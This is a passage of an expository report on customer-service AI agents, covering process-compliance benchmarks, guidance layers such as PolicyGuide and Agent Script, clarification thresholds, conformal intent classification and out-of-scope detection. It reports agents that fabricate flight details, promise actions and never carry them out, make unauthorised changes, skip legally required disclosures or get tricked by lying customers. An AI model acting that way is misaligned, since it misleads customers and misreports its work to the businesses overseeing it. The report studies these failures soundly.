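About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, compared with 76–78% of Mistral's. Mistral beat Kimi in the shop on results alone, but Kimi was ahead once faults were counted. No model completed all four runs without a fault on more than 24% of tasks. Mistral often miscalculated refunds and made up flight details, while GPT-5 sometimes told customers it would carry out an action they had just confirmed, then never called the tool.

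The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline and agreed with the judge in about 94% of them. They did not do the same for the conversations the judge had passed, so the true number of faults may be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, which could have favoured it. On the other hand, the count treats every fault alike, although telling a customer that a ticket is non-refundable under slightly the wrong rule is less serious than changing a booking without permission.

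In regulated industries, some steps are legal duties. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Regulation E, the American rule on electronic payments. If a customer reports a wrong transaction by phone and the bank requires written confirmation, the bank has to say so during the call and give the address. An agent that files the dispute without mentioning the letter leaves the same database record as one that mentions it, but its customer doesn't know that she has to write to the bank.

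CXBench has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The researchers turned the regulations into 53 rules, each linked to the evidence a conversation should contain. Ordinary code checks the order of steps and the use of tools. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks whatever depends on wording, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise.

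Seven models each attempted every task once, for 840 runs. The agent reached the right result in 582 runs (69%), but it also followed the required process in only 116 (14%). Four out of five runs with a correct result therefore included a skipped or forbidden step. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 did best, passing both checks in 22% and 21% of their runs. In banking, the agents reached the right result in 132 of 140 runs but followed the process in only 8 of those.

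These figures depend heavily on the judge, which was the only check to reject 329 of the 466 runs that reached the right result through a faulty process. The other 137 also broke a rule that ordinary code could check, so even without the judge, nearly a quarter of the right results involved a violation. The judge doesn't seem to have been too strict. An expert reviewed 120 conversations and passed 27, whereas the judge passed 33. But the researchers had used those same conversations to refine the judge, and their experts were software engineers, so a lawyer might decide some cases differently. Genesys, which sells contact-centre software, helped fund the study and employs one of the researchers.

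CXBench also tests the effect of a single safeguard written in code. In the normal setup, the agent can only prepare a draft, and ordinary code submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. When GPT-5.4 submitted requests itself, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. With the checks on submission itself excluded, the share was 18.3%, which is not significantly different from 20.8%. The code guaranteed the confirmation, as a confirmation step in CALM would, but had no measurable effect on disclosures and other duties earlier in the conversation.

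### Guidance from outside the model

If models skip steps, developers can try to lead them through the procedure. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called JourneyBench to compare two ways of giving an agent the same procedure. A static agent gets the whole procedure in one long prompt, while a dynamic agent sees only the current step and its tools. After each of the dynamic agent's tool calls, ordinary code reads the result and selects the next step. In a loan application, for example, the code selects one step if the risk is acceptable and another if it is high. The dynamic agent is therefore close to a written flow in which a language model carries out each step.

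A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a tool call, adds one or changes the order. Otherwise the score is the share of details the agent entered correctly. Over 703 conversations, GPT-4o averaged 0.564 as a static agent and 0.717 as a dynamic one. Nearly all the difference came from conversations in which something went wrong.

| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
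|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer can't supply a detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

When a tool failed, the static agent often carried on as if it had worked. The dynamic agent usually stopped, because the code blocked the next step. With this guidance, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 0.649, higher than GPT-4o without it. But the code couldn't prevent errors within a step. An agent might run the right credit check but enter a score of 700, copied from an example in the tool's description, when the customer had said 720.

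Balaji and colleagues work at Observe.AI, which uses the dynamic design in its own products and reports that the design handles more than 6,000 calls a day. That volume shows the design is practical but doesn't measure how well the calls go. Their scoring also favors the dynamic agent because it rewards exact agreement with the flowchart that the agent's code follows. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may handle long prompts much better.

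In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, and left it in charge of the conversation. They first had GPT-5.4 turn each τ²-bench policy into a flowchart, which they checked by hand. Before each reply, a second copy of the model goes through the flowchart, finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and sends the agent its next instruction. Ordinary code tracks the position in the flowchart. The table gives pass^4 in percent.

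| Company | GPT-5.4 alone | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46 | 62 |
| Shop | 60 | 61 |
| Phone company | 19 | 61 |

The small gain in the shop was not statistically significant. Kang and colleagues' analysis of the policies suggests that the phone company gained so much more because a flowchart helps most when the order of steps matters. More than half of the phone company's requirements prescribe an order, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it, compared with fewer than 5% of those at the airline and the shop.

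Putting the flowchart in the prompt did not make GPT-5.4 better at making permitted changes for any of the three companies, and on a set of 40 shop tasks its overall pass^4 fell from 57.5% to 35%. The benefit came from tracking the agent's progress outside the agent.

To check the process as well, two of the researchers independently wrote down which steps the phone company's policy requires and in what order. GPT-5.4 got the right result by the right steps in 17.5% of runs alone and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. A rival safeguard that checks only the final change to the customer's account scored 13.1%. Blocking that change can't correct earlier mistakes, such as a diagnosis the agent may already have skipped.

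PolicyGuide also made agents harder to trick. Simulated customers who lied about what they were entitled to got a forbidden change in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide, compared with 20% with GPT-5.4 alone. The guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation.

The software is still much weaker than a written flow, because a black-box model decides whether each step is complete. The software also blocks only the first unauthorised change after a customer's message. If the agent retries immediately despite the advice, the change goes through. In CALM, the agent can't reach the transfer without passing the confirmation step, however often the model tries.

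The size of the gain is also uncertain. In single runs, GPT-5.4 without guidance solved 38.4% of the phone company's tasks in this study, while the LLM Stats leaderboard lists 98.9% for the same model. Different settings for the model, the prompt or the simulated customer could explain the gap. An agent that already gets 98.9% of results right has little left to gain on results, though it may still have much to gain on process, which the leaderboard doesn't measure. Without guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better than GPT-5.4 on the airline's tasks, and PolicyGuide raised Sonnet's pass^4 only from 72% to 78%.

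### How far to trust the tests

Simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations from all three companies, and they found errors by the simulated customer in 47% of the airline's conversations, 40% of the shop's and 16% of the phone company's. The errors made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. An airline score of 80% may therefore be close to the best any agent can achieve, although newer simulators may make fewer mistakes. A simulated customer's mistake can also help the agent pass. Cao and colleagues found cases where the agent passed by accident because the customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out an action.

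Scripted customers are also easier to serve than real ones in some respects. They have a definite goal and a script that leads to one right answer, whereas a real customer who has lost a wallet may not know what she wants. In the phone company's tests, agents generally did worse with a customer written as an anxious retired librarian who knows little about technology than with one written as an office worker who patiently follows instructions.

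These four studies of process are all from 2026, but the leading models are now GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and CXBench tested nothing newer than GPT-5.4 and other models of its generation. Anyone who judged this design by the phone company's scores in mid-2025 would have badly underestimated it a year later. It is unclear whether models have improved as fast at following procedures. GPT-5 hid far fewer faults than Mistral, so better models can be more compliant, but in CXBench the models with the most correct results were not reliably the ones that followed the rules.

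None of these studies tested a fully written agent or human staff on the same tasks. A fully written agent would presumably skip fewer steps but also complete fewer requests, as the fixed pipeline in clem:todd did. People in call centres forget disclosures too, and a bank choosing between an agent and its current staff would need to know how often. The tests are good evidence that models which make their own decisions often break procedure, but they don't establish how much a company would gain overall by writing the procedures down.

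### Requests that no flow foresaw

The best argument for letting the model decide comes from requests that involve several rules at once. One τ²-bench customer wants to remove a passenger from a booking for two, but the airline's policy forbids changing the number of passengers. The right solution is to move both passengers to a cheaper fare and refund $5,244. A "remove passenger" flow would probably end in a refusal unless its author had anticipated this solution. Another customer wants three extra bags, a different passenger and a better cabin, all paid for with a gift card. GPT-5.1 found the right reservation, confirmed the changes and made all three.

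Developers can't write a flow for every combination of faults. Barres and colleagues built their phone tasks from 15 groups of faults, which combine into 2,285 tasks. Developers could instead write one procedure per fault and run the procedures in sequence, which takes less work than the number of combinations suggests. But this works only if the procedures don't interfere with one another and someone has foreseen each fault. A customer whose problem isn't on the list gets an apology or waits for an employee. The agent would still get a perfect score on tests of process compliance, even though it didn't solve the customer's problem.

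Prescribed steps can also be wrong. Cao and colleagues noticed that some τ-bench tasks leave out legitimate solutions, so an agent that finds one is marked as failing. Written flows can have the same gaps, and there the customer suffers. CALM's transfer flow, even when followed correctly, would mention a fee just as the money leaves the account. A model free to answer the customer's question first would serve them better.

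The strength of this argument depends on the purpose of the step. With Sophia's booking, the customer cares about the refund, and how the agent arrived at it makes little difference. With a disputed payment, the bank has a duty to tell the customer about the letter, so a correct result doesn't make up for failing to do so. Confirmation before a transfer is similar, because its purpose is to catch cases in which the agent is wrong about the result. A company could therefore let a model look for solutions while ordinary code enforces the few steps that the law requires or that protect against irreversible mistakes. CXBench's submission control already does this for confirmations, and similar code could block the filing of a dispute until the agent has sent the required notice.

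Such code doesn't make the model predictable, and no written procedure shows what the model will never do. Instead, the agent's tools limit what it can do. If it has no tool for closing an account, it can't close one, and if the refund tool rejects amounts above $200, persuading the model won't raise that limit.

### Agentforce

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, has followed a similar course with a commercial product. In 2024 it launched Agentforce, a platform for agents that rely on a language model to choose their actions. In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives had become more cautious. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, said that people at the company had been more confident about language models a year earlier. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, the chief technology officer for Agentforce, said that models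 begin to leave out instructions when given more than about eight.

Vivint, a home security company and Salesforce customer, had told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation. Sometimes the agent didn't, and nobody could explain why. Vivint and Salesforce solved the problem with a written trigger that sends the survey every time. As with the omissions in CXBench, the agent could solve the customer's problem and the conversation could look successful without the missing step.

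These are anecdotes, and Salesforce had a commercial interest in telling them because it had just introduced a remedy, Agent Script. In this language, developers combine prose instructions with conditions, variables and fixed transitions between topics. Ordinary code evaluates the conditions and can run some actions without calling the model. For example, a developer can make the refund tool unavailable to the model until a variable shows that the customer has proved her identity. The model still interprets messages, chooses among the available tools, fills in the details and writes replies. If the script contains only prose, the model decides nearly everything.

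Salesforce also reported in December 2025 that Agentforce was bringing in more than $500 million a year. This revenue shows that companies are willing to pay for such agents, but not that the agents follow instructions or that Agent Script makes them do so. Testing that would require a comparison like Kang and colleagues', in which agents handle the same requests with and without the script and someone checks the steps they take.

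Rasa's Mantle, which appeared a year after Salesforce's Agent Script, divides the work similarly. Rasa came to this design from written flows, and Salesforce came to it from agents controlled by a model. In both products, the developer must now decide for each step what the model may not choose.

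## A bank's intent classifier that asks when it is unsure

Wahde and Virgolin want the agent to ask for clarification when the match is imperfect, but they don't say how imperfect it has to be. Asking about every message wastes people's time, but an agent that never asks will eventually cancel the wrong card. Researchers at Microsoft had worked out a rule for deciding when to ask by 2000.

### When a question is worth asking

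Let p be the probability that the agent has read the message correctly, L the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking. Acting costs (1 − p) × L on average. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose p is 0.95 and asking a question causes the customer a loss of 1 unit of time and patience. If showing a balance to someone who wanted something else causes a loss of 5 units, the expected loss from acting is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the agent should show the balance. If wrongly cancelling a card causes a loss of 200 units, the expected loss is 10, so the agent should ask. The agent should act only when p is above 1 − c/L, where c is the loss from asking and L is the loss from a wrong action. This threshold is 0.8 for the balance and 0.995 for the cancellation, so a single threshold for all intents will be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

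The rule also helps with the stolen card that the classifier labels "replace card" with a score of 0.97. If that mistake costs 200, the rule gives an expected cost of 0.03 × 200 = 6, so the agent asks despite the high score.

This simplifies the method Horvitz used in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut could do nothing, ask or act. The expected value of each option is a straight line in p, and the best option changes where the lines cross, which gives one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain, much as the flow for cancelling a card begins by freezing it.

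The value of asking can change during a conversation. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes Presenter, a program that changes slides on spoken command. If the user keeps rejecting its guesses, Presenter lowers its estimate of the value of asking for another confirmation, and after the third turn it starts to troubleshoot. The paper's other program, a receptionist, asked a visitor to repeat a sentence when the speech recognition was poor. Offering a choice of interpretations would have made little sense, because all of them came from garbled words.

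The system can misread the answer to its question, but the simple rule assumes that the answer resolves the uncertainty. AT&T's commercial phone systems accepted a wrong reading 1.8% of the time even for yes-or-no questions, and 8.3% of the time for the open question "How may I help you?", which had about 250 possible intents (Williams, 2010, *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*).

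It also assumes that every misreading costs the same. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, use a more general quantity, expected regret. For each thing g that the speaker may want, it measures how much worse the chosen action a is than the best action for g, and weights the difference by the probability of g:

expected regret of a = Σ P(g) × [U(best action for g, g) − U(a, g)]

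If every misreading carries the same loss L, this equals (1 − p) × L. But suppose the losses differ, and "replace card" has a probability of 0.7 and "freeze card" 0.3. Replacing the card of someone who needed a freeze carries a loss of 200, and freezing the card of someone who only wanted a new one carries a loss of 5. The expected regret is 0.3 × 200 = 60 for replacing and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for freezing. Freezing is much better than replacing, even though "freeze card" is the less likely intent, and asking a question, with a loss of 1, is better than either.

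Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether people behave this way. In one experiment, 118 participants read scenes such as a friend in a kitchen saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated how likely they were to ask which cabinet. Ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was more than one possibility, but no further when there were three instead of two. They rose by only 4 or 5 points when a mistake would have worse consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. If a bank modelled its agent on these habits, the agent might ask too rarely before high-stakes actions.

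### Calibrated scores

The rule works only if p is a real probability. An intent classifier's scores add up to 1, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the classifier is right. A classifier is calibrated if, among messages it scores at 0.95, about 95% of its readings are correct. Suppose only 88% are. For an action with L = 15, the agent would calculate an expected loss of 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 and act, but the true figure is 0.12 × 15 = 1.8, so it should have asked. Williams warns that in some dialogue systems a score of 0.5 may correspond to a probability of 0.9 or of 0.1.

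Developers can check calibration with labelled messages that the classifier didn't train on. They group the messages by score and compare each group's average score with the share of messages classified correctly. If the two differ, they can correct the scores with a method such as Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve relating the scores to the observed results.

This is hardest for the most dangerous actions. Cancelling a card without asking requires p to be above 0.995. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, the bank would need about 600 labelled messages with similarly high scores, all classified correctly. Few banks will have that many for a rare request, so for permanent actions it is simpler to always ask, as a confirmation step in a flow does.

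A language model may not give a confidence score. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), the prompt lists the possible intents and an "out of scope" label, and the system uses the label the model returns. CALM's language model also issues commands without scores. A bank can still run tests to estimate how often each label is right, but that average doesn't show which messages with that label are doubtful.

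### Planning several questions ahead

The cost rule considers one decision at a time. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, plans a whole conversation. The "partially observable" part is what the user wants, which the agent can only infer. The agent keeps a probability b(s) for every possible state s of the conversation and updates it after each action a and each new observation o, such as the output of a speech recogniser:

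b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum runs over the previous states, and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This lets weak evidence accumulate. Suppose "freeze card" and "replace card" start out equally likely, and the agent receives a sentence over a noisy phone line that is twice as likely to come from someone who wants a freeze. The probability of "freeze card" rises to 2/3. A second, equally informative sentence raises it to 4/5, whereas a system that judges each sentence separately might reject both.

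Developers give the agent a reward for each outcome, and a program searches for the policy with the highest expected total. Williams describes a small travel-booking system that earned 10 points for the right ticket, lost 10 for the wrong one and lost 1 for each question. If one question always revealed the right ticket, the agent should issue the ticket without asking once p exceeded 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, where 20 is the difference in points between a right and a wrong ticket. The cost rule implies the same threshold. A POMDP can also handle a question that only partly resolves the uncertainty. Williams notes that Horvitz and Paek's approach is equivalent to a POMDP that gives no weight to future rewards.

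The extra planning takes a lot of computation. With only three cities, Williams's example had 1,944 states. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes exact solutions as computationally intractable, so practical systems rely on approximations. In simulations, the POMDP still did better than hand-written strategies, and its lead over a simpler learned policy grew as speech recognition got worse.

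But the resulting policy is hard to interpret. Paek, who had helped to develop the earlier systems, set out the practical objections in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006). He describes a customer who complains that the system did something puzzling after several exchanges. Everything in a learned policy is interwoven, so correcting that one action may require changes to the rewards, the states or how much future rewards count. Adding a single variable means learning the whole policy again. Paek also points out that developers set the rewards by intuition, though the system's behaviour is very sensitive to them.

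Developers at the telecommunications company Orange showed the same resistance. According to the company's *From research to industry*, they preferred a simple system to a learned one that had been shown to halve the number of failed dialogues, because they cared more about robustness, readability and maintainable code.

Wahde and Virgolin's rule forbids learned policies of this kind because they choose the agent's actions. Williams describes a compromise in which a hand-written program lists the permitted actions at each turn and the planner chooses among them. The program can guarantee, for example, that the agent verifies a password before it transfers money. Salesforce and Rasa divided the work in much the same way fifteen years later. The cost rule needs no compromise because it is one line of readable code. The classifier supplies p, and the bank writes down L and c, so anyone can inspect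 and dispute them.

### Conformal prediction at ING

den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, take a different approach. Two of the four researchers worked at the Dutch bank ING. Their method, CICC, doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It turns the scores of any intent classifier into a set of intents that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%.

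It starts with a calibration set of n labelled messages that the classifier hasn't trained on. For each message, the developers calculate a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the classifier's score for the correct intent. A correct intent that scored 0.9 gives 0.1, and one that scored 0.05 gives 0.95, so high values mark bad mistakes. They sort these values from lowest to highest and take number k, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up:

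k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

If we call this value q, the prediction set for a new message contains every intent whose nonconformity score is at most q, meaning every intent whose classifier score is at least 1 − q.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new message comes from the same source as the calibration messages, its nonconformity score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, k is 950, so the score has a 950/1,000 = 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case the set contains the right intent. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to a black box too. A poor classifier has the same 95% guarantee but produces larger sets.

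CICC then follows one of three branches:

- If the set contains one intent, the agent acts on it.
- If it contains a few, the agent asks the customer to choose among them.
- If it contains more than a maximum, usually seven, the agent rejects the message as too ambiguous, and asks the customer to rephrase or passes the conversation to an employee.

Suppose a customer writes "my card isn't in my bag", and the classifier gives "freeze card" 0.62, "replace card" 0.27 and "cancel card" 0.06, with the remaining 0.05 spread thinly over dozens of other intents. The response depends on the guarantee the bank has chosen. This example assumes 999 calibration messages and uses invented values of q.

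| Guarantee | q | Lowest score admitted | Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.45 | freeze | freezes the card |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.20 | freeze, replace | asks, with two options |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.05 | freeze, replace, cancel | asks, with three options |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.001 | dozens of intents | rejects the message |

A stricter guarantee therefore means more questions and eventually more rejections. CICC uses the same α whether the action shows a balance or cancels a card. A bank can add the cost rule afterwards, so that the agent still asks before a high-stakes action when the set contains only one intent.

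If no intent reaches the minimum score, the set is empty, and the published algorithm would ask a clarification question with no options. This can happen when the classifier is better than the guarantee requires. In an additional run on a collection with 12 intents and a 90% guarantee, the sets contained one intent for 90% of messages, and the method asked no questions and rejected nothing, so the other 10% must have had empty sets. Developers can avoid empty sets by choosing a stricter guarantee or by always including the highest-scoring intent.

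### Clean benchmarks and real customers

den Hengst and colleagues tested CICC on six public collections in English and on about 20,000 messages in Dutch from a bank. In the table, "covered" is the percentage of accepted messages whose prediction set contained the right intent. The guarantee differs because the researchers chose the best setting for each collection.

| Data | Intents | Guarantee | Covered | Settled at once | Options per question | Rejected |
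|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTOD | 12 | 99% | 99% | 100% | – | 0% |
| ATIS, flights | 26 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 2.5 | 0% |
| C150, many subjects | 150 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.7 | 0% |
| ACID, insurance | 175 | 98% | 98% | 87% | 3.0 | 3% |
| HWU64, home assistant | 64 | 95% | 95% | 82% | 2.8 | 1% |
| Banking77 | 77 | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
| Banking77, Google's Dialogflow CX | 77 | 90% | 91% | 66% | 2.6 | 2% |
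| The bank's own messages | 61 | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

On C150, a clean benchmark, the agent could classify 97% of messages without asking a question, with a 99% coverage guarantee. On the bank's own data it could do so for only 25%, even with a lower guarantee. The number of intents can't explain this, because C150 has more than twice as many. Real messages are probably vaguer, and similar intents in a real bank are harder to tell apart. A bank that used C150 to estimate how many questions its agent would ask would have underestimated the number by a factor of about 25.

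The 91% also overstates the method's performance, because it leaves out the rejected messages. If 11% of customers are rejected and 91% of the rest see the right intent, only 81% of all customers see it on the first attempt. A much simpler method that always offers the five highest-scoring intents showed the right one to 91% of all customers, though it questioned all of them. Another method acts if an intent scores above 0.9 and otherwise offers the top five. It found the right intent for 88% of customers, acted without asking for 42%, and rejected nobody. Den Hengst and colleagues mark it down for missing the 90% target, but a bank might well prefer it if a list of five options annoys customers less than a request to rephrase. The study didn't measure that.

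Some of the rejections look harmful. In one Banking77 message, a customer wrote that she had misplaced her card and wanted to know where she had last used it. The prediction set included "lost or stolen card", "compromised card" and nine other intents, so CICC rejected the message. A person at the bank would have offered to freeze the card immediately. CICC rejects messages based on the number of possible intents, regardless of their urgency, which is a more serious problem for an agent that may receive an emergency.

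The wording of the question matters too. CICC used a small language model, Vicuna-7B, to generate its questions. One customer reported that someone had used the account in a town the customer had never visited, and asked the bank to put a hold on it. The two candidate intents were "compromised card" and "cash withdrawal not recognised", meaning that the customer doesn't recognise a withdrawal. The generated question was whether the account was compromised "or your card not recognised for cash withdrawal", which describes a faulty cash machine. The prediction set was reasonable, but the question misstated one of its options. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors, and a template listing the intents in approved wording would prevent this one. Den Hengst and colleagues add that a template, or a prompt without the customer's message, also prevents prompt injection.

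The sample questions also lack a "something else" option, so a customer who is asked "was it declined or not working?" has no obvious answer if it was neither. Adding that option would take little work, and the bank could use those responses to identify when the prediction set was wrong.

### What an average conceals

The 90% guarantee is an average over all messages, so coverage can be lower for a particular intent or customer. Fraud reports, for example, might well make up only 1% of messages. The classifier could then leave the fraud intent out of the prediction set every time a customer reported fraud, and average coverage would fall by no more than one percentage point.

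The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the agent is right when it acts without asking. If the agent acts immediately on 25% of messages and the sets omit the correct intent for 9% of all messages, those errors could fall mostly on the immediate actions or mostly on the questions. Errors in immediate actions are more dangerous because the customer gets no chance to object. Den Hengst and colleagues calculated coverage separately for sets of different sizes and got mixed results, which they attribute partly to intents with few examples. They also tried variants of the method that produce larger sets for harder messages, but the plain method gave questions with the fewest options, and they used it throughout.

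Label errors also affect the guarantee, though less obviously. Banking77 contains the message "what is the matter?" with the label "direct debit payment not recognised". Nobody could infer that label from the text, and CICC's set for the message contained more than 30 intents. Den Hengst and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Cecilia Ying and Stephen Thomas on label errors in this collection, and suggest conformal prediction could help find more.

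Suppose 2% of the labels in a calibration set are wrong and the classifier scores those labels near zero, so their nonconformity scores are near 1. If the bank wants a 99% guarantee, the value q falls among these mistakes, and the agent has to include intents that the classifier scores near zero. Customers then get long questions and rejections because of labelling errors. Someone should read the calibration messages with the highest nonconformity scores before the bank uses them. Some will be correctly labelled messages that the classifier misread, and these have to stay in, because removing them would make the guarantee false.

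### Messages that fit no intent

A prediction set can't contain the right intent if it isn't one of the agent's intents. Like DAISY's sentence matcher, an intent classifier finds a nearest match even when a customer asks a card-services agent about a mortgage.

CICC can use its rejections to detect such out-of-scope messages. On a version of C150 that includes them, the plain method scored an F1 of only 0.07 because the classifier's sets were so small that almost none exceeded the limit of seven intents. The problem was where the cutoff was set, since the method still rated a random out-of-scope message as more uncertain than a random ordinary one about 88% of the time. Choosing α and the maximum set size using known out-of-scope examples raised F1 to 0.91. On Banking77 with added out-of-scope messages, it raised F1 from 0.76 to 0.90.

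With the tuned settings that produce these improvements, the agent would also ask ordinary customers many more questions, and longer ones. The test on Banking77 was also fairly easy. The out-of-scope messages came from ATIS, so the agent had to notice that a question about flights wasn't about banking. A question about a mortgage would be a harder test, because it is much closer to what a card agent handles.

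*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tests a combination of models on real messages. The researchers' company, Telepathy Labs, runs a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. A small neural classifier reads each message first. If a separate measure suggests that the message is unlike the training data, the language model Llama 3.1-8B receives the three most likely intents and either chooses one or answers that none fits.

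The researchers trained the language model to output "none" without using any real out-of-scope examples. They removed the correct intent from the list of candidates for ordinary messages and trained the model to reject the remaining ones. They then compared the trained and untrained versions on 6,492 real messages labelled by people, with the language model checking every message.

| | Untrained | Trained |
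|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope recall | 40% | 70% |
| Out-of-scope precision | 51% | 51% |
| Accuracy on ordinary messages | 77% | 86% |

Training helped a lot, but the results are still far below the benchmark scores. If 100 of 1,000 messages are out of scope, the trained model finds 70 of them and wrongly flags about 68 requests the agent could have handled. The agent should therefore tell a flagged customer that it isn't sure it can help, rather than that it can't, and offer the most likely intents or a transfer to an employee.

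Sending every message to the language model brought no benefit. The trained system's overall F1 was 0.857 when the language model received only moderately uncertain messages and 0.850 when it received all of them. With the untrained model, F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.748 as it received more messages. Llama 3.1-8B is small and dates from 2024, so today's leading models may do considerably better. However, *EARS* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf language model is unreliable at judging which production queries an assistant should decline, a judgement that depends on task-specific rules. Its remedy is to have people label a sample of real queries and to revise the model's instructions until the model's accuracy passes a threshold, such as 80%. This process is also called calibration, but it improves the model's labels and doesn't turn a score into a probability.

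The share of out-of-scope messages varies widely between companies. At one online gaming company, about 68% of the test messages, which came from live conversations, were out of scope. Zaera and colleagues' system classified only 56% of the in-scope messages correctly. A rival method found 95% of the out-of-scope messages but classified just 41% of the in-scope ones correctly.

### When customers change

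The argument about ranks holds only if new messages resemble the calibration messages, but what customers write about changes. A bank may launch a new card, or criminals may start a wave of fake text messages, and thousands of people will describe something that isn't in the calibration set. Researchers call this drift. It may lower the promised 95% to 85% even if the software stays the same. Den Hengst and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

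A test on randomly divided data can't show whether a threshold will still work when customers' messages change over time. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies when a language model should give up on a problem, tests whether a threshold set on one half of the data works on the other. Over repeated random splits, the share of abandoned problems was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. This is good evidence that setting a threshold is easy when the data stay the same. A bank should also set the threshold on messages from January and test it on messages from June.

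The bank can watch for some changes in customers' messages without labelling any. If the agent settles a smaller share of messages at once, or questions and rejections become more frequent, the messages have probably changed. But if the classifier misreads a new kind of message with high confidence, these figures won't change. Customers' answers to clarification questions won't reveal the error either, because the agent asks only when it is unsure.

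The bank therefore needs people to label a random sample of all messages, including those the agent acted on immediately. With 300 labelled messages and true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage will usually fall between about 87% and 93%. A weekly sample of that size would soon show a drop to 80%, but a drop to 89% would take months to confirm. Rare intents for which mistakes are costly need extra samples, since 300 random messages may include only three reports of fraud.

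### Unequal errors between groups of customers

Average coverage can also hide differences between groups of customers. Suppose 90% of a bank's messages come from customers who write standard Dutch, and the prediction sets cover 93% of them. The other 10% come from customers who write in a regional dialect or are still learning the language, and the sets cover only 63% of those. Overall coverage is exactly the 90% the bank promised, but the sets miss the correct intent for more than a third of the smaller group's messages.

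A difference like this can arise unintentionally. If a dialect is rare in the training data, the classifier has been trained on fewer of its expressions. On the phone, an accent can cause speech recognition errors before the classifier receives the text. The classifier may also give high confidence scores to its wrong answers, in which case it would ask these customers fewer of the questions that could have corrected the errors.

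den Hengst and colleagues don't report results by dialect, age or first language, so their study can't show whether the bank's customers were treated equally. The gap between the English benchmarks and the Dutch messages isn't evidence about language, because the intents, the classifier and the source of the messages differed as well.

The direct remedy is to calculate q separately from each group's own messages, so that the guarantee holds within each group. The formula needs at least 19 calibration messages per group for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. Several hundred would be more sensible, because coverage varies by chance when the calibration set is small. Developers can also calibrate each intent separately, which would protect customers who report fraud, but some intents may have too few examples. ATIS has intents with only one.

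To do this, the bank has to know which group a customer belongs to. It can usually see the app's language setting and whether the customer is typing or speaking. It normally has no record of a customer's accent, and guessing the accent from a recording would raise other problems. The bank can still recruit volunteers from groups it can't identify to test the agent and compare the results, even if it can't adjust the threshold for those groups during a live conversation.

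Separate calibration also doesn't give everyone the same service. Customers whose messages the classifier handles poorly will have larger prediction sets, so they will answer more questions and have more messages rejected. That is better than having the wrong card cancelled, but they incur c more often than other customers. To make this happen less often, the bank has to improve the classifier itself, starting with more examples of how these customers write and speak.

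## Woebot and Tessa: scripted therapy chatbots compared with generative ones

Almost any harm a therapy chatbot does comes from what it tells people, because it can't freeze a card or move money. Woebot, an American chatbot for people with anxiety or low mood, appeared in 2017. According to CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?*, its maker reported that 1.5 million people had used it. Woebot led them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and rewrite distorted negative thoughts.

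Woebot's maker, Woebot Health, called it a rules-based agent. Staff writers composed every sentence, clinicians reviewed the text, and the conversation followed a large decision tree. Learned classifiers processed what users typed and selected the branch. Woebot Health (2024) lists five things they were used to detect: the kind of problem, the user's mood, what the user was doing, whether the user had stopped answering the question, and language that suggested danger. Wahde and Virgolin recommend this division of labour.

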